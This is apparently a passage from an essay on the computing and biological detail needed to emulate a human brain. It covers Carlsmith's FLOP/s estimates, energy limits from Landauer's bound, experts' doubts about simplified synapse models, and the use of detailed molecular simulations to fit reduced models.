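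Learning could need more computation, since it involves much of the chemistry described so far. Carlsmith thinks it probably fits within the same range, partly because learning is slow, and a process that takes minutes does not need an update every millisecond. He also points out that the brain seems to use much less energy for learning than for electrical signals, and that existing models of learning need few operations.

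The argument from slowness seems the best of these to me, and the Benna-Fusi synapse supports it by covering time scales up to a lifetime with about 100 operations per update. The energy argument is weaker, because a reaction that uses little energy can still take a lot of computing to simulate. Existing models are weak evidence too, since researchers often chose them because they take little computing to run.

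Carlsmith thinks it more likely than not that 10^15 FLOP/s is enough, and puts the chance that more than 10^21 is needed below 10 percent. He warns that these numbers "should be held lightly" and that the experts he interviewed may have leaned towards low estimates.

His target also differs from an emulator's, because he asks how much computing would let a machine perform tasks as well as a human brain, given the right software. Such a machine would not need any particular person's memories and could use methods that no brain uses. A copy of one person has to preserve differences that don't affect ability, such as which of two equally good options the person tends to choose. It also has to change over the years as that person might have changed. An emulation whose synapse model has a slightly wrong rate of forgetting could pass every test of skill on its first day but lose the person's childhood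 memories within a year.

Describing each synapse with twelve numbers instead of one affects memory and data requirements more than speed. The computation still fits within 10^17 FLOP/s, but the emulation has to store all of these numbers, and researchers have to measure them, which is much harder.

### What 20 watts allows

Carlsmith also uses Landauer's limit, the same limit that counted against Tuszynski's estimate, to set a ceiling on the brain's computing. He divides the brain's power by the minimum energy for erasing one bit:

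20 watts / (3 × 10^-21 joules) ≈ 7 × 10^21 bit erasures per second

If each operation the brain performs erases at least one bit, its 20 watts can support at most about 7 × 10^21 operations per second. The true figure is probably much lower. Cells power most of their irreversible steps with ATP, and splitting one ATP molecule releases about 8 × 10^-20 joules, about 27 times the minimum energy needed to erase a bit. At one ATP per step, 20 watts would power about 2.5 × 10^20 steps per second.

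Tracking every protein in the brain would take about 10^30 FLOP/s, more than 100 million times the Landauer ceiling, and tracking every atom would take at least 10^43 FLOP/s. These figures measure the computation needed to simulate the brain's matter, not the number of irreversible operations the brain itself performs.

The first of the argument's two gaps is that a reversible step erases nothing and so has no minimum energy. Most molecular motion is reversible. In a spine with 80 assemblies of idle CaMKII, the subunits open and close about 38 million times per second, powered only by thermal motion. Across all the synapses in a brain, this one enzyme produces more than 10^22 events per second, which is already above the argument's ceiling. A brain could in principle compute with such events, but the signals known to carry information, such as spikes and vesicle release, use far more energy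 than the minimum, and nobody has found a reversible computation in a neuron.

The second gap is that a program may need many operations to imitate one physical event. A small protein that folds in 10 microseconds gives off enough energy to erase perhaps a hundred bits, but simulating it atom by atom takes more than 10^16 operations. If a synapse depended on the outcome of many such events, and no shortcut predicted them, even the program with the fewest operations could far exceed the ceiling. Carlsmith does not consider the energy argument conclusive, though he reports that several experts were quite confident in it. The argument limits how much computing the brain does, but only working reduced models can show that a program needing few operations exists.

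### Experts who expect to need more detail

Some of the people Carlsmith interviewed doubted that anyone knows enough to simplify. Erik De Schutter, whose group developed STEPS, told him that many common simplifications in neuroscience lack a solid scientific basis, and that nobody can yet set a limit on the biological detail that might matter. Stephen Larson, who co-founded OpenWorm, a project to simulate a roundworm, said that the machinery of the postsynaptic density could in principle add many orders of magnitude of computation per synapse. He added that its main job might be to keep one synaptic strength stable, which is hard for a structure made of short-lived molecules. *HillTau* cites an estimate that the postsynaptic density contains 1,400 kinds of protein.

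Eve Marder, who studies small circuits in crabs and lobsters, argued that a modeller who does not know what a circuit has to do cannot tell whether a simplification has removed something essential. I find this the hardest objection to answer, and it applies to every reduced model described here. Bhalla knew which features of the dendrite to keep because he had decided that its job was to detect the order of its inputs. His two-variable version would have lost any other job that the same molecules do. These objections are reasons to regard simplification as unproven, but none of the three researchers pointed to a brain function that a reduced model has been shown to miss.

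In an informal poll at Sandberg and Bostrom's 2007 workshop, most participants favoured levels 4 to 6 on the pair's scale, which run from networks of spiking neurons to the metabolome. Two participants thought that parts of levels 8 and 9, the states and distribution of protein complexes, might be necessary at first, but they expected a mature emulation to run mostly at level 4 or 5. The poll covered a small group of people already interested in emulation, so it is weak evidence of what neuroscientists in general think.

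Randal Koene, a neuroscientist who has long worked on brain emulation, treats the brain as an engineer would treat an unknown device. In his approach, the modeller divides the brain into parts small enough that each one's behaviour can be reproduced from recordings of its inputs and outputs. How small the parts must be therefore depends partly on what instruments can record.

Zanichelli and colleagues list gap junctions, specific proteins, glial cells and neuromodulators among the features whose importance is still poorly understood. Their estimate for a human-scale simulation, about 10^19 FLOP/s and 1 to 3 petabytes of memory, assumes simplified neurons and leaves out nearly all of the chemistry. Their approach uses molecular measurements mainly to identify cell types and set the properties of synapses.

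In a proposed "detail-first" strategy for roundworms, larval zebrafish and fruit flies, researchers would record the activity, wiring and molecules of the same animal, then test which details a model needs to predict how that animal responds. This is the most direct test proposed so far. But zebrafish larvae are only days old and fruit flies live for a couple of months, so these animals cannot show which details keep a human memory intact for fifty years.

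### Using the detailed model once

Simulating molecular detail only at first, to develop a reduced model, takes far less computing than simulating it all the time. A modeller could build a complete simulation of one kind of synapse, compare it with experiments, and run it on many different stimuli. The results would provide data for fitting the reduced model and a separate set for testing it.

Simulating all the proteins of one synapse in real time would take a little under 10^15 FLOP/s, so a million runs of 100 biological seconds each would take about 10^23 operations, or 15 hours at El Capitan's full speed. The same number of operations would simulate every protein in a human brain for about a tenth of a microsecond.

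The total amount of computing is therefore feasible, but each run has to compute its steps in order. At the speed of the MCell spine simulation, 100 biological seconds take two to three months, and a complete synapse would be slower still. This makes it impractical to simulate hours of potentiation directly. Modellers would instead have to use short molecular simulations to find reaction rates, put those rates into a faster model that covers minutes, and fit a still simpler model for days and years. Errors can accumulate at each stage, and modellers would have to check the last model directly against experiments.

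A reduced model is quick to refine. In Bhalla's protein-production example, one run of the full model took about 60 seconds, while 746 runs of the reduced HillTau version took a total of 18 seconds. Most of the effort goes into choosing test stimuli, including rare events and long histories, that would expose a missing variable.

The detailed model can also be wrong, since many of the rates it needs have never been measured, and a reduced model fitted to it will reproduce its errors. Bhalla notes that modellers can instead fit HillTau directly to laboratory data. This avoids copying those errors, but the reduced model remains untested under conditions that nobody has measured.
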